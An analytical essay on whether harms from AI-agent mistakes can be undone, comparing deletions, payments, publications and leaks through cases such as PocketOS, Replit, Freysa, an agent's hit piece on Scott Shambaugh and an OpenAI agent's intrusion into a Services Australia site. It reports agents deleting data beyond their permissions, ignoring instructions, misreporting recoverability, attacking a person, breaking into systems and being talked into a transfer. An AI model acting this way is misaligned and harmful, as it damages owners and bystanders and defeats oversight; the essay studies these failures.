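A backup helps only if the deletion doesn't reach it. Hosting companies often keep a customer's database on a volume, which is a virtual disk, and let the customer save snapshots. Snapshots stored on that volume protect against a bad edit, but not against someone deleting the volume. A synchronised folder has a similar weakness, because it copies deletions to every device.

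Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, posted that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying his wife's computer, according to The Indian Express' *'I nearly had a heart attack'*. He said iCloud had already synchronised the deletion, but Apple keeps removed files for 30 days, and tens of thousands were downloading as he wrote. The only source for the story is his post, which doesn't say whether the download finished.

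How much data a deletion destroys also depends on the age of the latest backup. Customers of the hosting company Railway can schedule daily, weekly or monthly copies, according to Railway's *Backups*. Suppose the bakery chain takes 200 orders a day. If it copies its records daily, a deletion at a random moment loses 100 orders on average and 200 at worst. With monthly copies, the average loss is about 3,000 orders, and a three-month-old copy leaves out about 18,000.

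Some systems hide deleted data at once but erase it only after a waiting period. Until then, the data can be restored quickly and completely. With a 48-hour wait, a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the manager is back at work.

Restoring a backup can also destroy whatever people have added since. Waghmare and Sufi saw this happen with single files, and restoring a whole database can destroy more. If the agent deletes 50 customer records on Monday and the manager restores Monday's copy on Friday, the bakeries get the 50 records back but lose about 800 orders. An engineer could instead restore the backup as a separate database and copy only the missing records into the live one. This takes longer, and somebody has to know which records are missing.

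A hasty restore may be hard to undo. Replit, which sells an AI coding agent and hosts the resulting apps, lets customers restore a live database to any second in the past seven days by default. According to its documentation, the restored data replaces the live data, and the customer can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The next day, the founder described what had happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

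The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It came across login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's host. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. A single call to Railway deleted the live database and the snapshots on the same volume in nine seconds.

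When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The excessive permission is better established. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab maintains that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that this token had the widest access possible and that Railway hadn't made the right choice obvious.

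Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, although the payment company was still billing them.

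Most people heard this version. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that PocketOS's customers had lost reservations and new signups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records "significant data loss".

But Railway had recovered the data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes Crane's Sunday post that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper told ABC the same. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back with "all their data". Tom's Hardware, which had earlier reported a loss, updated its account in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

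Crane had been consulting lawyers and criticising Railway in public the day before, so his agreement is good evidence that the recovery happened. The claim that it was complete comes from Railway. Neither side has explained how they combined Friday's database with the bookings made or reconstructed on Saturday, a step that can easily lose or duplicate records.

Everyone misjudged the failure at first because they couldn't see the usable copy. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups. The agent's call also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. For about two days, the deletion looked permanent to PocketOS, although the right people at Railway could reverse it in half an hour. Restoring the data could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

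### Other customers, other answers

Another Railway customer had made the same call by mistake eleven days before PocketOS's agent did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked whether Railway could recover the volume from any internal copy, but the thread shows no recovery. An employee answered that the call deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour wait applied only to deletions through Railway's website.

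If Railway really keeps disaster backups for everyone, it may have had a copy of this customer's data too. The employee may not have known about the backups, or Railway may use them only in exceptional cases. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, which most customers can't count on. Whatever the reason, two customers made the same call and got different answers about whether it could be reversed.

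After the PocketOS recovery, a third customer asked for similar help. Someone had run a command that destroyed the tables inside a database but left its volume in place (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The forum's accepted answer was that Railway had a snapshot for deleted volumes but couldn't reverse commands run inside a working database. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting it and was trying to rebuild the tables from its log of changes. In another thread, *URGENT*, a user had wiped a database, and Railway replied that it had no internal snapshots it could restore in such situations.

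These cases show the risk of counting a deletion as recoverable just because the host might have a copy. A business can rely on a backup that it controls, keeps elsewhere and has practised restoring. Without one, recovery depends on what the host has kept and whether its staff will look for it.

### Replit's rollback and a lost television season

In July 2025, Replit's agent also misjudged whether its own mistake was reversible. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent when it ignored his repeated instructions to change nothing and deleted a database. According to SaaStr, the deleted data included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

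The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. If he had believed it, he might have treated a reversible loss as permanent and started again.

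The size of the remaining loss is less clear. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration with real data, and that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. But SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work before the deletion, and much of that may have survived. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive also promised a refund, which would compensate Lemkin for some of the trouble.

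In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*. The backup system had failed, so the old edit can't be restored. The raw footage survived, so editors can make the season again, though the new edit may differ from the old one. The premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone.

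The claim that an AI agent erased the season comes only from Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. TV4, the broadcaster, blamed "the human factor". Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Both accounts could be true if a person carelessly gave an agent access. Because the agent's role is unconfirmed, the case is for now better evidence about backups than about agents.

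### The cost of a deletion and who bears it

The reported losses range from a few days' disruption to several hundred days of work, but they are probably larger than typical losses, since journalists rarely write about a deletion that someone quickly reversed. Crane didn't put a price on PocketOS's loss. Until the data was recovered, PocketOS was missing the records that all its customers needed to operate.

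PocketOS's agent was doing a small job when it caused this loss. The size of a deletion depends on what the agent can reach rather than on the importance of its task, so a trial in a test environment doesn't keep failures small if the agent can find a password to the live one. To keep failures small, people would have to limit the agent's permissions as well as its assignments.

People would have to act in advance, because nobody can stop a deletion that finishes in nine seconds. Afterwards, they can still keep it from spreading to other copies, for example by disconnecting a second computer before it synchronises. They can also stop the agent from trying to repair its mistake and overwriting data that an engineer could have saved.

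Compensation is harder to arrange for people further down the chain. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, but not necessarily with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Once Railway had recovered the data, any claim against these companies would mostly have covered the outage and the cost of working around it. Recovery therefore reduces what a vendor might have to pay, even if its agent is just as likely to delete another database.

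PocketOS is still a good example for people who think large failures are acceptable if they are recoverable. It lost its whole live database and was operating again within days, and Crane told ABC that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI. However, PocketOS recovered from a copy it didn't know existed. If Railway hadn't kept that copy, the same action by the agent would have caused a permanent loss.

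### How payment rules decide what can be undone

A payment rarely destroys information about the earlier state. If the bakery's agent pays $5,000 to the wrong supplier, both banks have a record of who had the money before. Reversing the payment depends on who has the authority to move the money back, and each payment system has its own rules about this.

Card payments are among the easiest to reverse. Under Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, a cardholder can dispute a charge within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The grounds include unauthorised charges, wrong amounts and goods that never arrived. The card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Card networks also have a procedure called the chargeback, in which the buyer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The usual time limit is about 120 days, though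 it varies with the reason for the dispute.

These rules mostly protect buyers from other people's mistakes. If the bakery's agent orders 500 kilograms of flour instead of 50 and the mill delivers 500, the mill has charged the right price for the order. The bakery then has no obvious ground for a chargeback and must ask the mill to take the flour back.

With a bank debit, the recipient pulls money from the payer's account. In the US, Nacha governs the main network for these payments. Its rules let a consumer's bank return an unauthorised debit up to 60 days after settlement, but for a business account the bank must usually act by the second banking day. A business that sends payments through this network can reverse a duplicate, or a payment with the wrong amount or recipient, within five banking days, but the reversal may fail if the recipient has emptied the account.

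The Federal Reserve describes payments through Fedwire, its system for large wire transfers, as final and irrevocable once processed. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, a sender who makes a mistake can ask the recipient's bank to cancel an accepted payment, but the bank doesn't have to agree. If it refuses, the sender must persuade the recipient or go to court.

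Payments on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, usually don't go through a bank that could reverse them. The US Federal Trade Commission warns consumers that they can typically get such a payment back only if the recipient returns it.

| Kind of payment | Who can reverse it | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card, US consumer | Card issuer, after a valid dispute | 60 days from the statement |
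| Unauthorised debit, US consumer | Consumer's bank | 60 days from settlement |
| Unauthorised debit, US business | Business's bank | Second banking day |
| Direct debit in euros, EU consumer | Consumer's bank, without needing a reason | 8 weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised |
| Wire transfer | Recipient or recipient's bank by agreement, or a court | No fixed period for agreement |
| Blockchain transfer | Normally only the recipient | None |

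It is less clear when a payment by an AI agent counts as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. This makes sense for a relative who borrows a bank card and spends too much. If courts treated an agent the same way, a consumer who gave it a password could be responsible for payments they never wanted.

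### Citibank's $900 million mistake

Even a final transfer may be reversible by law, but reversing it can take years. On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to Revlon's lenders. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, which included the whole outstanding principal and was mostly Citibank's own money. Three people had approved the payment, but they misunderstood which boxes to tick in the bank's software.

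Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. New York law normally lets people recover money they paid by mistake, but an exception called discharge for value can protect a creditor that was owed the money and didn't know the payment was a mistake. In February 2021, a federal trial judge ruled that this exception protected the lenders that kept the money.

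An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. It held that the exception didn't apply because the loan wasn't due until 2023, so the lenders weren't yet entitled to the principal. It also held that the payment was suspicious enough that the lenders should have asked Citibank about it, since Revlon was in financial trouble and nobody had announced that it would repay the loan early.

Citibank won the right to the money almost 25 months after sending it. At an interest rate of 2% a year, going without $500 million for that long would cost about $21 million, not counting legal fees.

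The case supports the view that misdirected money is recoverable, but only for a payer with enough cash to survive a lawsuit. The recipients were also identifiable, had money to return, and were within reach of an American court. If the money had gone to a fraudster who quickly spent it, the payer might have won the case and recovered nothing.

### Freysa and the limits of a blockchain

An AI agent called Freysa made a smaller but more final transfer in November 2024. Its developers had set up a game in which Freysa controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Players tried to talk the agent into releasing the money. They paid a fee for each message, and most of the fee went into the pool.

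The first 481 messages failed. In the 482nd, a player told Freysa that its function for approving transfers was for money coming in, then offered to contribute $100. The agent called the function, which sent the entire pool, about $47,000, to the player. None of it came back, and the rules entitled the player to keep it.

Because this was a game, the loss doesn't show how often working agents misdirect money. But the agent made a real mistake about which way the money would go, even after 481 refusals. If a business's agent had made the same mistake with the same kind of payment, the business would have had to rely on the recipient's goodwill to get the money back.

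People have occasionally reversed a blockchain transfer by changing the ledger. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks. In July, most of the network adopted a software update that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The waiting period gave people time to act, much as delayed deletion does for data. But a user who sends $5,000 to the wrong address can't expect the network to change its software.

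### Limiting, freezing and repaying a payment

The size of a misdirected payment is easier to limit than that of a deletion, because a bank can refuse any payment above a set amount. The $47,000 and $900 million cases are both unusual, so they don't show how much working agents typically lose. But a business that sets a daily limit can work out its worst case from how often somebody checks the account. If the bakery's agent can send no more than $2,000 a day and the manager checks every Friday, the agent can misdirect at most $14,000 between checks.

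Even if a payment is final, a bank can sometimes contain the loss by freezing money that is still in the recipient's account. In 2024, an FBI team that helps fraud victims quickly contact banks froze about $562 million of the $848 million at stake in its cases, or 66%. These were fraud cases in which the team thought a freeze was worth trying, so the rate for all mistaken payments may be quite different. A freeze doesn't return the money, but it keeps the recipient from spending it while the parties argue.

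Someone other than the recipient can compensate a person who loses money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities that fraudsters trick into sending certain bank transfers, normally up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the victim can be repaid even if the fraudster has vanished. The scheme doesn't cover a payer who enters the wrong account number, and it is unclear how it would treat a payment if a fraudster tricked an AI agent into making it without deceiving the agent's owner.

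A reversal can also move the loss to somebody else. Suppose a customer's agent buys a $300 cake from the bakery without permission, and the customer wins a chargeback after the guests have eaten it. The customer gets the $300 back and the agent's vendor loses nothing, but the bakery is left without the cake or the money.

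## Published content and leaked secrets

When an AI agent publishes an article or leaks a secret, it changes what outsiders know, and nobody can reliably change that back. For example, a stranger who receives a customer's medical history can delete the file and promise to keep quiet, but will still know what was in it. A mistaken payment of $5,000 can be reversed, because the recipient no longer has the money after returning it.

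The exception is a disclosure that nobody has seen yet. If the bakery chain's agent posts the staff's wages on the website at 3 a.m., and the manager deletes the page ten minutes later before anyone opens it, she has restored the earlier state exactly. Once somebody has read the page, she can only contain the harm by keeping others from reading it, or compensate for the harm.

### What a correction leaves behind

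Suppose the agent falsely claims on the chain's website that a rival bakery has rats. The manager can remove the post, but other people may have kept copies. A correction helps only with readers who see it, and some of them won't believe it. Others will believe it but still feel uneasy about the rival's bread.

A correction can fail mainly because too few people see it. Say the rival loses 300 customers because of the post, and half of them see a correction. If 80% of those who see it return, the rival regains 120 customers and is still missing 180. Even if everyone who saw it returned, the rival would still be missing 150.

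Experiments can measure how well corrections work on people who do see them. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections did not quite undo the effect of the false claim. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, roughly the difference between 52.5% of one group holding a belief and 47.5% of another. This effect is small and only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

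Results varied around this average in ways that matter for AI agents. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when people had met the claim several times, when its source seemed credible, or when time had passed before the correction. An agent's owner who notices a false post within an hour and corrects it on the same page therefore has a good chance of undoing most of its effect on people who return to that page. The chance is much lower if the owner notices after a month, when other sites have repeated the claim.

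People can also accept a correction without returning to their earlier opinion. In three experiments by the political scientist Emily Thorson (*Belief Echoes*, 2016), people read damaging information about a political candidate and then learned it was false. The corrections changed what people believed, but the false information still affected their attitudes to the candidate, even when the correction came immediately. Those attitudes may matter more than the beliefs to someone whose reputation is at stake.

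### The article about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent wrote an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. The fullest account is Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave agents working with little supervision. It proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written up the task so that new programmers could practise on it. Matplotlib's volunteers were also struggling with a large volume of poor AI-written code, and they required every contribution to involve a person who understood the change. Shambaugh therefore closed the request.

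The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates to 11 February. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened and was protecting his territory. According to Shambaugh's first post, the agent also presented invented details as fact and used personal information it had found online. The agent then posted a link to the article in the discussion of the rejected code.

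Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply, which drew wide attention. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its article rather than to his reply or the original discussion. This is a rough count by the person the article attacked, and some of those commenters may have known all the facts and still thought he should have accepted the code. But it suggests that the article and his reply partly reached different people.

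The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that they came from an AI tool and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. However, removing the article made the correction less clear, because the notice said only that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh reports that some readers concluded that the attack on him had never happened as described, so he asked the site to restore the full text and explain exactly what was wrong with it.

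The agent published an apology within about two days of the attack, but the attack stayed online, so anyone who followed an old link could read the accusations without seeing the apology. Shambaugh asked GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent had its account, to keep the account so that the public could see what had happened.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and described routinely giving the agent very short instructions, such as to respond to comments without asking. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally, then left it running for six days after the article appeared.

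Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the article appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account was active day and night. The operator's story cannot be verified, and the instructions they published, which told the agent not to "stand down" if it was right, may be incomplete or invented. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator also deleted the machine the agent ran on, which probably makes the cause harder to establish.

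Shambaugh suffered most of the harm, while the operator lost an agent. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal details from commercial databases, and had time to respond at once. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did, and none had an obvious reason to think its own model needed fixing.

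Unlike the previous failure, Ars Technica's mistake had an identifiable author with a reputation to lose. Readers knew whom to blame, and more than 1,300 of them commented on the site's statement. The site corrected itself within days. Both failures were modest in size, and neither was fully reversible.

Shambaugh would have struggled to get compensation. To sue the operator, he would have had to find out who it was. He would also have had to point to false statements of fact, because American defamation law generally protects opinions, such as the view that somebody is insecure. A lawsuit can also fail because nobody believed the claim. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had quickly worked out that it was untrue, and Walters could show no harm.

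### Passwords and access keys

Leaked secrets are a different problem because the harm often depends on whether the secret still works. If the bakery's agent puts an access key (like the token that PocketOS's agent found) in a public file, deleting the file does little good because others may have copied the key. The manager must create a new key, give it to every program that needs it, and then cancel the old one, which stays public but no longer works.

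Cancelling a leaked key stops further misuse of it but doesn't undo past misuse. Suppose the key opens a database of 10,000 customers, and a thief copies 50 records a minute. If the manager cancels the key after an hour, the thief has 3,000 records and the other 7,000 are safe. After three hours and twenty minutes, the thief has everything, and cancelling the key protects only customers who sign up later. The thief may also have used the old key to create another way in, so the manager has to check for that.

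GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in code that people published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2023 that one group of attackers had begun to use Amazon keys within five minutes of their appearing on GitHub. Owners are often much slower to disable leaked secrets. Over 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

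A year earlier the share had been nearly 70%. If owners keep cancelling keys at this pace, halving the number that remain will take almost eight years. Many of these keys may belong to forgotten projects, in which case nobody is working to cancel them.

GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. Testing whether a key still works is a fairly direct measurement, but a working key may open only an empty test account. GitGuardian also scanned 43% more public code changes in 2025 than in 2024, so although the number of leaked secrets grew, the number per change fell by about 6%.

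AI may still be making the problem worse. GitGuardian found that code changes made with AI assistance contained leaked secrets about twice as often. AI may not be the cause, since people who rely on it may have less experience or publish larger changes. GitGuardian also found that people had exposed over 24,000 secrets through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, in MCP's first full year of wide use. An agent that uses a company's email and payment systems needs keys to both, so giving agents more to do creates more keys that can leak.

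Agents can also find secrets that people have left in workplace tools. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents began outside code repositories, in chat and project-management tools such as Slack and Jira. A business that lets an agent search its old chat messages may therefore give it passwords that nobody remembers sharing.

A leaked key fits fairly well with the view that failures must be recoverable to be learned from, as long as somebody cancels it in time. It fits less well with the view that failures must be small, because a spending limit on the agent that leaked the key does not apply to a stranger who uses it.

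### Medical records, fingerprints and trade secrets

A patient can't cancel a medical history and get a new one. The theft of therapy records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, shows how harmful such a leak can be, although AI played no part in it. A hacker copied the records in late 2018, and patients learned of this in October 2020. The hacker demanded a ransom from the company, then demanded money from individual patients, threatening to publish notes from their sessions. The breach affected about 33,000 people.

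Vastaamo went bankrupt in early 2021, and a Finnish court sentenced the hacker to more than six years in prison in 2024, but neither outcome made the notes private again. Compensation is hard to rely on in a case like this, because the company that had failed to protect the records soon had little money left to pay it. Other clinics could still learn from the breach by encrypting their notes and closing the weaknesses the hacker had used, although this did not help Vastaamo's patients.

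Fingerprints are also permanent, but institutions can change how much they rely on them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The agency thought that criminals could do little with them at the time but acknowledged that this might change as technology improved, so nobody could say then how large the loss would eventually be. An employer can reduce what a thief can do with a stolen print by requiring a card or a code as well.

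A leaked trade secret can also lose its legal protection. American law protects a recipe or a design as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and other people don't generally know it. If the bakery's agent posts the recipe for its best-selling loaf on a public website, rivals who read it there may be free to use it.

If the agent instead emails the recipe to a single rival, a court may still be able to order the rival not to use it or pass it on. A similar rule covers confidential documents that one side accidentally sends to the other during an American lawsuit. Once the sender gives notice, the recipient must return, set aside or destroy the documents and can't use them until a judge decides the matter, even if its lawyers remember what they read. This kind of containment depends on the recipients being few, known and afraid of the court, so it doesn't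 work for anonymous readers of a website.

### The weights of an AI model

An AI model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. A developer can withdraw a faulty version that runs only on its own machines, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it can't withdraw a copy that someone else holds.

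In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too widely to remove. The leak was permanent, but it doesn't seem to have harmed Meta much. In July 2023 the company published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

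A leak of a more dangerous model could be far worse, because whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Llama 2 to answer harmful requests, and the model kept its general abilities. Meta could improve the safeguards in its next model but couldn't restore them in copies that other people had changed.

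Supporters of open release argue that it helps people correct AI. Independent researchers can study the weights and find faults the developer missed, and users can keep a working version if the developer closes or makes the product worse. This is a good argument for faults that users want fixed. But a criminal who benefits from a fault won't install the repair, so open release lets more people find a problem while leaving no one able to fix it in every copy.

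Model weights are easier to contain than passwords because the files are very large. If the weights take up a terabyte and the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief needs almost twelve days to copy them all, whereas a password would get out in a tiny fraction of a second. The delay gives staff time to notice and stop the copying. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting outgoing traffic for this reason.

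After a theft of model weights, the developer can learn how the thief got in, and other developers can strengthen their security. Under the view that the correcting system must survive, most such thefts would therefore count as failures that people can learn from. But the lessons protect the next model, and if the stolen one can help somebody build a weapon, society may have to defend against it for years. The thief may also be beyond the reach of any court that could order compensation.

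### Eighty-eight days at Services Australia

Someone usually discovers a deletion when they look for the data, but a leak leaves the original in place, so the victim may see nothing wrong. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, took almost three months to learn that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites.

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got Services Australia's statistics website to carry out its instructions without a password. The agent read parts of the site's internal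 program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI discovered this only because it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. It had recorded the Australian incident by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia for another four weeks. It then wrote to an agency address meant for security tips from the public.

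| What happened | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the website | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the website offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

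Services Australia's part of the delay was short. Its staff took a day and a half to find the email and another four days to check the weakness and shut down the site. Most of the 88 days passed before OpenAI looked for the problem, or after it knew but before it told anyone who could fix it.

An earlier warning would have shortened the time in which somebody else could use the same weakness, though it couldn't have erased the agent's copies. According to the email, the agent had needed no account or password, so a criminal who found the same route could have followed it until 15 September. If the settings had contained a password, that would also have been at risk. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, patient records or other personal information. Services Australia also had to search its own logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what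 OpenAI described, and events are harder to reconstruct after three months than after three days.

The evidence so far suggests that the loss was small, and Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact. The disclosure was also easier to contain than most leaks to strangers, because OpenAI was a known recipient that had reason to cooperate and could search its own records for copies.

The small leak had large consequences. The government set up a task force, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said OpenAI would now tell affected parties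 immediately, even with only partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

OpenAI made these promises because of political pressure, not lost customers, and it is too early to know how well it will keep them. It also made them only after it had told its victim, Services Australia. If OpenAI had not looked through its old records, or had looked and kept quiet, Services Australia might never have known it had anything to complain about.

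### Deletion, transfer, publication and leak compared

The table describes what usually happens when an agent makes each kind of mistake.

| Action | Magnitude | Undoing | Containment | Compensation | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Depends on what the agent can reach | Often complete if a separate, recent backup exists | Too late for the data itself, but people can protect other copies | Practical for lost business, harder for family photos | Usually hours or days |
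| Transfer | The amount sent, which a bank can limit | Depends on the payment system and the recipient | A bank may freeze the money | Simple to calculate, if somebody is obliged to pay | Until somebody checks the account |
| Publication | Depends on who reads and believes it | Removes the page but not all of the belief | Works best before people copy the page | Hard to price, and impossible to claim from an unknown publisher | Usually short, because the content is public |
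| Leak | Depends on what the secret reveals or opens | Impossible once somebody knows it | Good for keys, poor for personal facts | Depends on proof of harm and a party able to pay | Often months or years |

Whether a deletion can be reversed depends most on whether there is a backup, which PocketOS's host had and the makers of the Swedish television show did not. Slow damage to records can go unnoticed for months. Whether a transfer can be reversed depends more on the payment system than on the amount.

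The harm from published content depends most on how much attention it gets. A false article does no harm if nobody reads it, but it can outlast any correction if thousands of people share it. The harm also depends on the subject, since a company with a press office can answer an accusation faster than a private person can. The author affects what happens next, because readers can put pressure on a newspaper but not on an anonymous agent.

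Leaks vary in every column. An owner who notices a leaked key within minutes and cancels it before anyone uses it may lose only the time it takes. The owner of one of the keys that have been public since 2022 may have lost data long ago without knowing it. A leaked diagnosis may matter little to one patient and cause another to lose a job, and the agent that sends the email cannot reliably tell which will happen.

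## Whether a harm that has been undone still brings correction

Railway helped PocketOS by recovering its deleted database, but the recovery may hurt the next customer if the companies involved now have less reason to prevent another deletion. The view that failures must be recoverable depends on people still learning from failures they have undone. Someone who thinks that failures must be small can reply that a lasting $500 loss at least hurts a little, while a $500,000 loss that is reversed overnight may not hurt anyone enough to make them look for the cause.

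### How recovery affects the decision to fix a fault

Suppose a vendor's agent wrongly deletes a customer's data 20 times a year. Each deletion affects data worth $50,000, and the vendor pays for whatever can't be recovered. Fixing the fault would cost $200,000 a year. Without backups, the vendor would pay $1 million a year for the deletions, so it fixes the fault. If backups restore 90% of the value for free, the vendor would pay only $100,000 a year, so it leaves the fault alone.

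That can be the right decision, because society gains nothing by spending $200,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm. But the $100,000 may leave out some of the harm, because customers may spend a weekend restoring their own data without telling the vendor.

The same fault can also cause harm that backups can't undo. Suppose one mistake in twenty is a leak instead of a deletion, and a leak costs $1 million. The fault then costs about $1.1 million a year on average, even with backups, and the vendor should fix it. But there is a 60% chance that the first ten mistakes are all deletions, and a vendor that has seen only deletions will still estimate the cost at $100,000 a year. In this example the backups make things worse on average until the first leak, because without them the vendor would have paid for the fix straight away.

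### What rocket launches suggest about large failures

The best-known statistical evidence on learning from failure comes from space launches. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied 4,663 attempts to reach orbit by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. Summaries of the study give either 426 or 443 failures, 9–10% of the attempts.

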